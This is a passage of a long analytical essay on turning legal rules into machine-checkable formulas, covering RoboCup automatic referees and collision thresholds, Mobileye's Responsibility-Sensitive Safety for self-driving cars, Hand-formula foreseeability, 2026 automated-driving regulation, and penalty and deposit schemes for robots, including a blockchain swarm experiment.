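In the RoboCup Small Size League, the league's own cameras hang above the field. Each robot carries a pattern of coloured dots that shows its team and number, and the league's software broadcasts every position to both teams. Nobody has to work out which robot was involved or choose between two robots' conflicting logs, but any error in the shared data affects everyone. Under the league's rulebook, teams should expect noise, delays and missed detections, and a person called the vision expert monitors the system during each match.

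The most common event is the ball leaving the field, which can be hard to detect even with these cameras. When a robot chips the ball into the air, the ball can appear from above to be outside the line while it is still inside, so the software needs a good filter to avoid a wrong call.

Programs called automatic referees read the tracking data and report fouls. At the time of Ommer's interview there were two, written by different teams, and a foul counted only if both reported it within a short time of each other. One is from TIGERs Mannheim, Ommer's own team, which had won the previous four competitions. Two rules limit this possible conflict of interest. Every automatic referee's source code must be public, and a false report from one program doesn't count unless the other reports the same foul. Either program can still block a real foul by failing to report it.

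A third program, the game controller, collects the reports, counts the fouls and signals stops and restarts to both teams. A human referee can override any of the software's decisions. Members of teams that aren't playing usually serve as referee and fill the other neutral roles. The league is therefore closer to Szabo's partly automated contest, with human referees, than to the fully automated one.

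Requiring two programs to agree reduces false accusations but misses more real fouls. If each program catches 90% of fouls and their errors are independent, both will catch the same foul only 81% of the time. Requiring agreement from any two of three programs would catch about 97%. If each program also wrongly reports 5% of harmless contacts, the two-program system would report 0.25% of them and the three-program system about 0.7%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the programs use the same cameras and apply the same rules. The league had hoped for a third program, and *New auto-referee from RoboTeam Twente* (Nicolai, 2023) announced one that would support the other two that year. Two years later, Ommer described only two as established.

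### The collision rule

Ommer told Robohub that even human referees find it hard to decide which robot caused a collision, so the league wrote a formula into its rulebook. It applies when robots from different teams collide. Call their velocities at that moment **v**_A and **v**_B, and let **n** be an arrow of length one pointing from A to B. The closing speed is

c = |(**v**_A − **v**_B) · **n**|.

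The program takes the difference between the two robots' velocities and calculates c, the part of that difference along the line between them. If c is above 1.5 m/s, the faster robot commits a foul, or both do if their speeds differ by less than 0.3 m/s.

When a robot driving at 2.0 m/s hits another that is retreating from it at 0.3 m/s, the closing speed is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 m/s. This counts as a crash, and only the faster robot is at fault because the two speeds are far enough apart. In a head-on crash at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s, the closing speed is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 m/s, and both robots commit a foul because their speeds differ by only 0.1 m/s. The table lists four more cases.

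| What happens | Closing speed (m/s) | Difference in speeds (m/s) | Foul by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 2.0 hits B, which is retreating at 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | A |
| A at 1.0 and B at 0.9 meet head-on | 1.9 | 0.1 | Both |
| A at 1.4 hits B, which is stationary | 1.4 | 1.4 | Neither |
| A at 4.0 hits B, which is retreating at 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Neither |
| A is driving straight at 2.0 when B turns across its path at 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
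| B at 1.6 drives into the side of A, which is passing at 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | A |

Measuring speed only along the line between the robots makes sense for glancing contact. A robot travelling at 2.0 m/s that clips a stationary one at 45 degrees has a closing speed of about 1.4 m/s and commits no foul.

The last two cases are harder to defend, because the rule does not account for who caused the encounter. In the final case, B rams A from the side and contributes all of the closing speed, but A gets the foul because it was travelling faster overall. Ommer mentioned that an angle calculation also helps determine fault, so the programs may handle this case better than the written rule. The league could also fix it by comparing how much each robot contributed to the closing speed. That comparison would not help in the second-to-last case, where B turned across A's path, so a program would also need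 a rule about who has priority.

Unlike the law of battery, the formula allows a gentle but deliberate bump and penalizes a complete accident at 1.6 m/s. Its cut-offs also mean that a small measuring error can change the ruling. If two robots meet head-on at 1.0 and 0.75 m/s, both commit a foul, but at 1.0 and 0.65 m/s only the faster one does.

### How the league came to measure crashes

In 2006, the year of Szabo's post, the league was called the F180 League and used a standard instead of a formula for contact between robots. RoboBulls' copy of the rules, *Laws of the F180 League 2006* (2006), made it a foul for a robot to make "substantial contact" with an opponent, meaning contact strong enough to knock the opponent off its position, heading or course. The rule was meant to protect slow or stationary robots, which an attacker's software should have detected and avoided. A human referee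 decided whether contact was substantial. If both robots were moving at similar speeds and the cause wasn't obvious, play continued.

The 2006 referee could therefore consider the cause of a collision, but the formula does not include it. When two robots collide at similar speeds and nobody can tell why, both are now at fault if they hit hard enough, whereas under the old rule neither was.

The change took more than a decade. RoboCup Small Size League's *Rules* page records the main steps.

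| Year | What the league changed |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Allowed automatic referees; told attackers to stay 0.2 m from the opponents' defence area at free kicks |
| 2010 | Introduced the shared camera system |
| 2017 | Banned pushing an opponent |
| 2018 | Made an automatic referee compulsory; defined a crash in measurable terms; punished collisions with yellow cards |
| 2019 | Began counting all fouls together, with a yellow card for every third one |
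| 2021 | Removed two fouls that depended on contact or position in a defence area; added challenge flags |

The Small Size League had allowed automatic referees for seven years by 2014, but permission alone did not lead to much automation. That year, *Sorry, No Humans Allowed*, by the B-Human team from a different league, noted that people still refereed every RoboCup football league that used real robots. By then, all Small Size teams had shared the same camera data for four years, which probably made it easier for them to accept a shared automatic referee later.

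One of the fouls the league removed in 2021 was for touching an opponent inside the opponent's defence area. Of all the league's rules, this was probably the closest to Szabo's simplest version of battery, since it depended on a touch in a marked place and not on speed. The league gave no reason for the removal in its list of changes. It also cut the number of fouls that stop play that year, so the organisers may have cared more about keeping the game moving than about any difficulty in detecting a touch. Robots may now bump into each other fairly freely as long as they don't crash or push.

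The 2026 rulebook keeps the thresholds in the collision rule. The changes listed for that year include robot colours, height and a new substitution area, but none affects crashes, the defence area or the number of fouls that earns a card.

The league's rules are legislation, not common law. A technical committee elected by the team leaders maintains them, and a referee's call doesn't set a precedent. If a new rule causes serious trouble during a competition, the league can change it only between phases, and only if every team leader agrees. The league's history supports Szabo's hope that contests would let people try out rules safely, but it doesn't test his preference for rules that grew out of judges' decisions.

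### The protected area

A rectangle called the defence area lies in front of each goal and measures 3.6 by 1.8 m in the top division. While play is stopped, and until a free kick has been taken, robots must stay at least 0.2 m from the opponents' defence area. They have two seconds to move away before a violation counts.

Under the rules, distance is measured from the robot's nearest side, and every robot is assumed to have a radius of 9 cm. A robot's centre must therefore be at least 29 cm from the area to leave the required gap of 20 cm. A robot whose centre is 25 cm away leaves a gap of only 16 cm, so it commits a foul if it is still there after two seconds.

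The grace period gives a robot time to leave the area, just as a visiting robot might need time to leave when its permission ends. Robots must also slow to 1.5 m/s when play stops. At that speed, a robot can travel 3 m in two seconds, far enough to cross the area from front to back and clear the extra 0.2 m. A stuck robot would still commit the foul.

This rule is a good test of whether software can enforce a boundary, but the area differs a lot from private land. During open play, an opponent may drive into it as long as it doesn't touch the ball there. The defending team's own robots, apart from the goalkeeper, must make their best effort to stay out. Nobody can grant permission either, so an automatic referee never has to check for consent, the most important defence to trespass.

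### Penalties and challenges

The game controller adds each foul to the team's total, and every third foul brings a yellow card. The team must then play with one robot fewer for 120 seconds of playing time, a fifth of a normal match. If the team already has two active yellow cards, the next becomes a red card, which lasts until the end of the match. A team that commits nine fouls in under two minutes of play would get two yellow cards and a red one, and lose three robots until the first yellow card expired.

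A crash doesn't stop the game or give the other side a free kick. If a team starts with no fouls, its first two crashes bring very little penalty, although a goal doesn't count if the scoring team committed this kind of foul in the two seconds before it. A crash also adds the same amount to a team's foul total as kicking the ball off the field. The human referee can correct for this by showing a card at once for a severe or repeated foul.

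Teams can dispute a decision with a challenge flag, an idea borrowed from American football. Each team starts with three flags and four timeouts. Every challenge uses up a flag, and a failed one also uses up a timeout. A team with no timeouts left can't challenge. This discourages trivial complaints, much as a fee for each claim would in Szabo's contest, but it also limits justified ones, because a team can get at most three of the referee's mistakes corrected.

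### What people still decide

The rulebook lists who or what makes each call. The table shows a selection.

| Event | What has to be decided | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The robots' speeds at contact | Software |
| Robot too close to the defence area | Distance and time | Software |
| Kick above 6.5 m/s | The ball's speed | Software |
| Goal | Whether the ball went in lawfully | Software stops play; a person confirms |
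| Pushing | Which robot is forcing the other back | A person |
| Deliberately holding the ball | Whether a robot is blocking access to it | A person |
| Tipping over or dropping parts | Whether this endangers other robots | A person |
| Unsporting behaviour | Whether it happened and how serious it was | A person |

Software makes most of the calls that depend on position and speed, though people don't fully trust it with goals. Many of the calls left to people require judgment about danger, seriousness or purpose. Damaging another team's robot counts as unsporting behaviour, and the referee chooses the penalty based on how serious the offence was. The RoboCup Small Size League gives "serious violent contact" as an example of conduct that can earn a red card, but sets no speed at which a crash becomes serious.

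A robot pushes an opponent if the two stay in contact, with each other or with the ball, and it exerts force that moves both robots towards the opponent's side. This is hard to measure because the cameras record movement but not force. If two touching robots travel together, the one behind may be pushing, or the one in front may be reversing at the same speed. Logs of their motor commands could help distinguish these cases, but the teams themselves would supply them.

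The league had expected pushing to be difficult for software to detect. In a test of automatic referees described in RoboCup Small Size League's *RoboCup 2014* (2014), a program could earn six points for detecting pushing three times, but only two for detecting violent collisions and identifying the robot at fault. It lost a point for each false report. The 2026 rulebook still leaves pushing to the human referee.

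Under the rules, if two robots push each other with similar force, neither is at fault, but if they crash at similar speeds, both are. Either choice is workable, though blaming neither robot allows some avoidable contact, and blaming both can punish a robot that did nothing unusual. Even a measurable rule can depend heavily on a decision its authors made beforehand.

According to the rulebook, its rules can't cover everything, so the referee should use judgement when they aren't explicit. This usually means giving a warning the first time and penalising a repeat as unsporting behaviour. Human football also leaves some decisions to the referee's judgement. *SoccerRef-Agents* (2026) reports that camera systems can measure offside positions precisely but can't judge subjective fouls or a player's intent.

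### How accurate are the automatic referees?

There appear to be no published figures on how often the league's current automatic referees are wrong, disagree, or are overruled by people. An early comparison between one program and a human referee used matches from 2014, four years before the league adopted its measurable definition of a crash. Ommer said the automatic referees have made play more fluent, but that doesn't show that their calls are right.

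The league has the data for a better test. Since 2016 it has published match logs containing the robots' positions and the referees' decisions. Researchers could run both automatic referees on the same logs and count the fouls that only one reports. This would take little effort and would show whether two programs written from the same rules apply them the same way. It would not catch mistakes that both programs make, such as those caused by a bad camera reading.

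Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer for each incident. In the 2014 test, a program's report counted as true only if the human referee made the same call. But the league introduced automatic referees partly because people can't follow every fast collision. If the software correctly detected a crash that the referee missed, its report would have counted as false.

Referees in human football make mistakes that experts can identify afterwards. For *VARS* (2023), a referee reviewed video of 3,901 fouls called during matches and judged that 368 of them, about 9%, were not offences. The paper gives the error rate as 10.7%, which doesn't match those counts. The sample contained only called fouls, so it can't show how many the referees missed. A fair test of the robot league would also need a sample of contacts that nobody called, with several people reviewing each one in slow motion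 without knowing what the software had decided.

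## Can the duty of care be written as a formula?

Under RoboCup's crash formula, the faster robot is usually held at fault, however carefully its team programmed it. After a crash on a public road, an injured person would normally sue in negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. Szabo left negligence out of his scheme, and his battery rule covers only touches that were probably not accidental, whereas most collisions between working machines will be accidents.

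Road users clearly owe one another a duty of care, so the hard question is usually whether somebody broke it. "Reasonable care" is a standard, and judges decide case by case what it requires. In Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks (1856), a water company's fire plug failed in an exceptionally severe frost and flooded a house. The company was not liable, because it had taken precautions against ordinary frosts. To encode that decision, a programmer would need to know how cold an ordinary frost is, which the judges did not specify.

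### Mobileye's five rules

Researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, tried to supply the missing numbers for driving. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of one interpretation of the duty of care.

One reason to write the duty of care as a formal model is that test driving alone proves little. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would have to drive it about 30 million miles, and a car that matched the human rate would still have a 37% chance of finishing without a fatal accident. To show that the car was a thousand times safer, the company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed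 the driving software.

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since other drivers can hem it in on a motorway and hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aimed for a car that never causes one. They wanted their interpretation to match how people understand the law, to let a car drive normally instead of blocking traffic, and to be provable. It has five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
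2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way; wait for others to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

"Recklessly" and "take care" are no more precise than "reasonable", so everything depends on the definitions underneath.

### The safe distance

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case that the model allows for, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the rear car would still stop in time. The smallest safe gap is

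d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2h),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed and t the response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a while responding, then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes no harder than h.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and h = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes. By then it is doing 21 m/s, and it needs another 55.125 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about two seconds at 20 m/s, which is the gap driving instructors commonly teach.

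When the gap is smaller than this, the situation is "dangerous", and each car has a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may not accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it is standing still, it may not set off. The front car may not brake harder than h. If the cars collide, whichever failed to respond properly is responsible.

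Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following these rules never hits the front car, provided that the front car keeps to its limit and doesn't reverse:

- The rear car may set off only when the gap is safe, so its journey starts from a safe moment.
- After any safe moment, either the gap stays safe for good, in which case there is no collision, or at some point it becomes dangerous.
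- When it becomes dangerous, the rear car still has just enough room to stop. If it responds properly, it won't hit the front car before the gap is safe again or it has come to a halt.
- If it has halted, it may not set off until the gap is safe. Either way, the next stage of the journey also starts from a safe moment, and the argument repeats.

A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Suppose car B swerves into a small gap ahead of car A. They were already too close lengthways, so B has to stop moving sideways. If it carries on and A runs into the back of it, B is responsible. RoboCup's formula gives the opposite result when a slow robot turns across a faster one's path. RSS can do better only because it measures sideways movement against lanes,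 which a football field doesn't have.

Applying these formulas requires knowing positions, speeds, accelerations and the layout of the lanes, but not anyone's state of mind. RSS is therefore objective in Szabo's sense, even though it interprets the kind of standard he wanted to avoid.

### Who chooses the numbers?

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how it changes at 20 m/s when one assumption changes. The last column gives the number of cars a lane could carry in an hour if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly that gap.

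| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| The front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| The front car never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,530 |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m | 1,170 |

A busy motorway lane carries around 2,000 cars an hour, so many drivers must already follow more closely than the first row allows. The formula can't determine whether those drivers are careless or the required gap is too long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and describe the choice as a trade-off between realistic assumptions and a usable car. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ for robots, human drivers and icy roads. Setting the parameters therefore requires the same value judgement as deciding what counts as "reasonable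 care", but people can at least see the parameters and argue about them before an accident.

The limit the model assumes for the front car's braking has the same role as the ordinary frost in Blyth. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s², because a child has run out, when the rear car is exactly 40.375 m behind. The front car stops in 20 m instead of 25. If the rear car braked at only 4 m/s², it would hit the front car at about 6 m/s. The rear car has to do more if it can under the fifth rule, and braking at 4.4 m/s² would be enough. But if its tyres couldn't manage that, the front car alone would be responsible under the model, because it braked harder than the assumed limit. A court would hardly call a driver careless for braking as hard as possible to save a child.

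One way to choose the values is to measure how people drive. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes an Arizona project that is using existing American data to do this for a set of driving-safety measures. Measurements would keep the values realistic, but a common practice can be careless. If most drivers follow too closely, values based on the data would treat that as reasonable.

The problem is easier in robot contests because the organisers can test every robot's brakes. If two robots travelling at 2 m/s both brake at exactly 2 m/s², respond in 0.05 s and accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², the safe distance is only about 20 cm.

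### Delays, bystanders and missing definitions

The proof assumes that each car always knows the other's position and speed exactly. The response time covers only the delay in reacting. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) rewrote the rules to include a delay in sensing, and argued informally that cars applying the original formula to delayed readings would crash.

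Delay also complicates blame, because two cars can record different start times for the same danger. If the rear car's readings are 0.2 s old, it travels 4 m at 20 m/s before the danger appears in its data. Its log could then show a response within the permitted half-second, while a roadside camera showed the same response 0.2 s late. A referee would have to decide which start time to use.

By definition, a car that follows the RSS rules is never responsible for a crash. Roohi and colleagues left open whether every crash has at least one responsible car when sensing is delayed. If not, RSS has the kind of gap that Shi and Naumov's "gap-free" laws are meant to exclude. Roohi and colleagues also noticed that the rules never let a rear car move forward again once it has come to a full stop in a dangerous situation. This was presumably a drafting slip, but an automatic referee would apply the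 rule as written.

The response time may vary. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider cars that send some of their calculations to other computers by radio, which can slow their reactions. Their system allows this only while the traffic situation would still be safe at the longer response time. Using the figures in the table, a car 50 m behind another could rely on its own computer with a response time of half a second, but not on a remote one that took a full second.

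RSS also checks cars in pairs, which keeps the calculation simple and the proof possible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of the rules into a logic of obligations and objected to the pairwise checks. A driver who brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. The first driver has hit nobody and may have responded properly to each neighbour, but could well be liable in negligence. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS permits a car to facilitate accidents between others. RSS doesn't address such accidents, so their conclusion depends on treating the omission as permission, though a manufacturer defending a claim would have good reason to do the same.

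They had trouble with the right-of-way rule too. If nobody may take the right of way and nobody has to give it, traffic stops, so they added a duty on the whole group of cars to let somebody go. Under their first version of the ban on taking it, a car sliding helplessly into a junction on a wet road would, absurdly, have had a duty to make everyone else give way.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered the fourth and fifth rules too vague to translate. That judgment seems too strong for the fifth, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an evasive manoeuvre mathematically. But their definition predicts the other car's path by assuming that it keeps braking at its current rate until it stops, or keeps accelerating if it is speeding up, and a driver who has just seen the danger will probably do something else.

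Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that researchers have proved the safe-distance result but have only argued that a car keeping that distance behaves responsibly, because the five rules have no formal definitions of their own. Each theorem also covers only one type of situation, so a complete set would need a huge number of theorems. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of safety measures, likewise notes that RSS doesn't consider certain edge cases.

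An incomplete set of rules can still be useful. Hasuo describes a design in which complex software drives the car while a simple program checks the safe distance. When the gap is about to become unsafe, a second simple program takes over and brakes. Nobody has to prove anything about the complex software in the situations the theorems cover.

RSS has the same problem with the Phoenix robotaxis as the fault rules used in simulation. Read literally, its limits apply to a car's motion regardless of what caused it, so of the two taxis, the one that another vehicle had pushed would be at fault.

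### Burden, probability and loss

A regulator would set the RSS parameters in advance, but a judge can weigh the costs of a precaution after the accident. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L.

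Suppose a robot could carry a $50 lamp that would remove a 1% chance of a $10,000 accident. The expected loss without the lamp is $100, which is more than the lamp costs, so not carrying it is careless.

*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the formula to compute whether an accident was foreseeable. Experts would first build a library of driving scenarios and approve the behaviour of a reasonable self-driving car in each. The burden is the difference in cost between what the real car planned to do and what the reasonable car would have done. The probabilities come from predicting how the situation could develop from a chosen moment before the accident, and the losses come from average American crash costs.

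In both examples, a child runs after a ball into the path of a self-driving car. The car is speeding on a residential street in one and driving under the speed limit on a highway in the other.

| | Residential street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the real car's plan | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of the reasonable car's plan or of stopping abruptly | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
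| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Probability × loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are illustrative, and one is wrong. Kraus and colleagues put the cost of "no accident" at $7,100, which is actually the average cost of a crash without injuries. Correcting it to zero changes neither result.

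The highway result depends almost entirely on how likely a fatal crash from behind is assumed to be. Stopping there carries a high burden because the car behind might hit the self-driving car and kill its passengers. The burden of 1,914,000 is slightly more than the cost of a certain death (1,869,000), so it appears to count a passenger's death in full, whereas the child's death counts at 45%. Even if the child were certain to die, the expected loss would be smaller than the burden. But if the crash from behind had a 40% chance of killing one passenger, and the other costs stayed the same, the burden would fall to about 757,000 and the accident would become foreseeable.

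The choice of when to start the analysis also matters. Kraus and colleagues start three seconds before the residential accident and two seconds before the highway accident, which they consider the last moments when the car could both predict and avoid the accident. But the obvious precaution for the speeding car was to slow down much earlier, before anyone saw a ball. Kraus and colleagues list the choice of moment among many unsolved problems, along with how to put all the costs on one scale and how to test the results when nobody knows the right answers.

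Kraus and colleagues also depart from the usual legal use of the formula. They describe it as a test of foreseeability, but courts that use it usually do so to decide whether the defendant breached the duty of care. An accident can be foreseeable and still not worth the burden of preventing. In the highway case, the better conclusion would be that carrying on was not careless, if stopping really was that dangerous. Whether anyone could have foreseen a child on the road does not depend on how closely the next car is following. If a program reported the accident as "unforeseeable", a manufacturer might take that as a reason never to plan for children on highways.

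### How does RSS do on real crashes?

No published study appears to compare RSS with the findings of courts or insurers on real crashes. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the model to crash types catalogued by the American road-safety regulator, such as rear-end collisions. This can show that the model produces an answer for common situations, but not that a court would agree with it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses part of RSS to assign responsibility for simulated crashes, so it doesn't test the answers against an outside judgement either.

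Tests of models other than RSS suggest some caution. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two computer models that are supposed to represent the same "competent and careful" driver. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in, one model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. The other generally braked much earlier than the human drivers had.

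### What do standards and laws require in 2026?

The closest thing to an industry standard for models like RSS is IEEE 2846, which a professional body for engineers published in 2022. It concerns the assumptions that safety models make about other road users. Hasuo calls the work towards it a notable example of efforts to use RSS in standards. Kraus and colleagues say that manufacturers using this approach run simulations to find ranges for variables such as speed, and treat events within those ranges as foreseeable. They object that the ranges are rigid and can miss a rare but serious event, such as the child with the ball.

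On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The central principle of the January draft was that a system must pose no unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under the adopted rules, manufacturers must also record safety data in the vehicle and monitor its performance on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

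The rules contain no general formula for careful driving. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring, and its "safety case", a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, and no method would be presumed better than another. A manufacturer could presumably use RSS in that explanation, and another could use a very different model.

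UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may differ because there are two legal instruments. One of them, a UN Regulation, was still going through a formal process on 30 July and would not bind countries that objected or chose not to apply it, according to a United Nations notice of that date (2026).

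Great Britain has taken a similar approach. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The government published its draft on 17 June 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft's ten principles cover behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. BIBA (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 9 September and that the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

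Kraus and colleagues would object to the human benchmark in both sets of rules. They point out that a self-driving car may predict a fast manoeuvre better than any person, yet fail to understand a cyclist who is trying to make eye contact before crossing. They argue that the car should therefore have to meet its own standard, which could be stricter than the human one for predicting manoeuvres and more lenient for reading a cyclist's signals. The lenient part is harder to defend than the stricter part, because the cyclist has no way of knowing which signals the car can read.

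Regulators also use these rules to decide which vehicles to allow on the road, not to determine who was careless in a particular crash. An approved car can still follow another car too closely on a wet night, and a court hearing a negligence claim would have to judge that journey on its own facts.

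## Who would punish and compensate, and would machines respond?

If a court finds that a self-driving car followed another too closely, the company responsible for the car pays and has a reason to change the software. In Szabo's contest, the robots themselves would have to pay inside the arena. He assumed the threat of losing property could motivate them. Some kinds of enforcement depend on that assumption much less than others.

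| Kind of enforcement | Does the machine have to respond to penalties? | Does the victim get paid? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that prevents the wrong | No | No | Tampering, wrong maps and emergencies |
| Automatic loss of a deposit | Not always, because a robot with no deposit left can be shut out | Only if the rules send the money to the victim | The robot can't lose more than its deposit |
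| Liability of a human owner or manufacturer | No, but people have to respond | Yes, if the defendant has the money | Bankrupt or unidentified defendants |

### Devices that can't trespass

Szabo described the hardware in *Proplets*, five years before "Robot law". He imagined a small device, built into or attached to a machine, that keeps track of who owns it and where it is. It looks up its owner's public digital key in a title registry and accepts only instructions signed with the matching private key. Alternatively, it takes instructions from a "home proplet" that the owner carries.

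A thief could try to cut the proplet out of the machine. Szabo's answer was "entanglement", making the machine useless without the proplet. For example, the proplet might supply the timing signals that an engine needs to run. If somebody tampers with the proplet's computer, it shuts down, erases itself or destroys itself, depending on how serious the tampering is.

The founders of the registries, who would often be the manufacturers, would write the tort rules. Each would set the rules for disputes within its own registry and negotiate with other founders about disputes between registries. For example, the founder of a registry of fixtures in a region might agree with the founder of a registry of movable objects on how those objects may behave when they pass through. Manufacturers would then program their devices to keep sensors and motors within the agreed rules, so a robot would stop at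 its neighbour's boundary and nobody would have to punish it.

*Proplets* is a design on paper. It gives manufacturers a lot of power, which is surprising from someone who trusted rules that had grown out of real disputes. Competition between registries would give buyers some choice, but nobody would negotiate for a pedestrian who isn't on any registry. Emergencies and wrong maps would still cause damage, so somebody would have to decide who pays for it.

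### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a robot saves 10 tokens by cutting across a neighbour's bay, and the referee detects one crossing in four. A penalty of *F* tokens then costs the robot an average of 0.25 × *F* per crossing. This must be at least 10 to cancel the gain, so the penalty must be at least 40 tokens.

If the robot's only property is a deposit of 25, it loses 6.25 per crossing on average and is still 3.75 better off. That deposit would be large enough to offset the gain from crossing only if the referee detected at least 40% of crossings.

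A deposit has a legal advantage over a later seizure because the robot hands it over in advance, so nobody needs separate authority to take it. But raising deposits also hurts lawful robots, because some are wrongly accused. With the 10 cm margin in the earlier marked-bay example, the system wrongly accused about 2.3% of lawful visitors. A penalty of 40 tokens would therefore cost each lawful visitor an average of 0.9 tokens per visit, and robots that stood to gain less than that would stay away.

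Compensation requires a different sum. If each crossing costs the bay's owner 6 tokens and the referee detects a quarter of crossings, the owner breaks even on average by receiving 24 tokens for each one detected. A robot facing that penalty would still cross whenever it gained more than 6. The organisers therefore have to decide whether to stop crossings or charge for them. A deposit of 25 covers the 24-token penalty but is too small to deter a robot that gains 10 from each crossing.

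All this assumes that the robot's software does the sum. A robot that always takes the shortest route won't respond, however large the penalty.

### Robots that ran out of tokens

In 2023, an early physical test of automatic deposits included robots that couldn't respond to penalties. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, put up to 24 small wheeled robots on a floor of black and white tiles. (A "Byzantine" robot is one that doesn't behave as intended, because of a fault or an attack.) The robots had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. Each wandered at random, sampled the floor once a second and formed its own estimate. It could exchange data only with robots within about 10 cm.

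Every robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a shared record designed to resist tampering, and a smart contract on it managed the tokens. It worked as follows:

- A robot staked 40 tokens each time it reported an estimate.
- When the contract had collected as many reports as there were robots, it averaged them. In later rounds, it first rejected any report too far from the current average.
- A robot whose report the contract accepted got its stake back, plus an equal share of the stakes behind the rejected reports.

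In the paper's example, the contract accepts reports from 13 of 16 robots. The other three lose a total of 120 tokens, and each of the 13 gains about 9.2.

The contract also paid every robot a basic income of 20 tokens at blockchain blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that all could afford to start reporting. A robot whose reports were always rejected would have no other income. By block 1,024, at least four hours into a run, it would have received 220 tokens, enough for only five reports.

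In the main experiment, 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 24 robots always reported that no tiles were white. Strobel and colleagues ran each version five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. With nine false reporters, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average of the reports would have been about nine points too low.

The paper gives the cut-off as 20 percentage points. If nine robots report 0% and fifteen report 25%, however, the first average is 15.6%, and a report of 0% falls within that limit. A later paper from the same laboratory gives the cut-off as 10 points, which fits the results much better, because the false reports are then 15.6 points from the average and the accurate ones 9.4. A tenth false reporter would also have pushed accurate reports just outside the limit, so the rule may have been close to failing well before false reporters became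 a majority.

Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls more than half the robots can make the blockchain untrustworthy. The contract punished reports for differing from the rest, so an honest robot could lose its stake through bad luck. In one long simulated run, two honest robots earned much less than the others because their early estimates were inaccurate. The contract did not punish trespass or collisions. The robots used infrared sensors to steer around obstacles, and their tokens were unrelated to how they moved.

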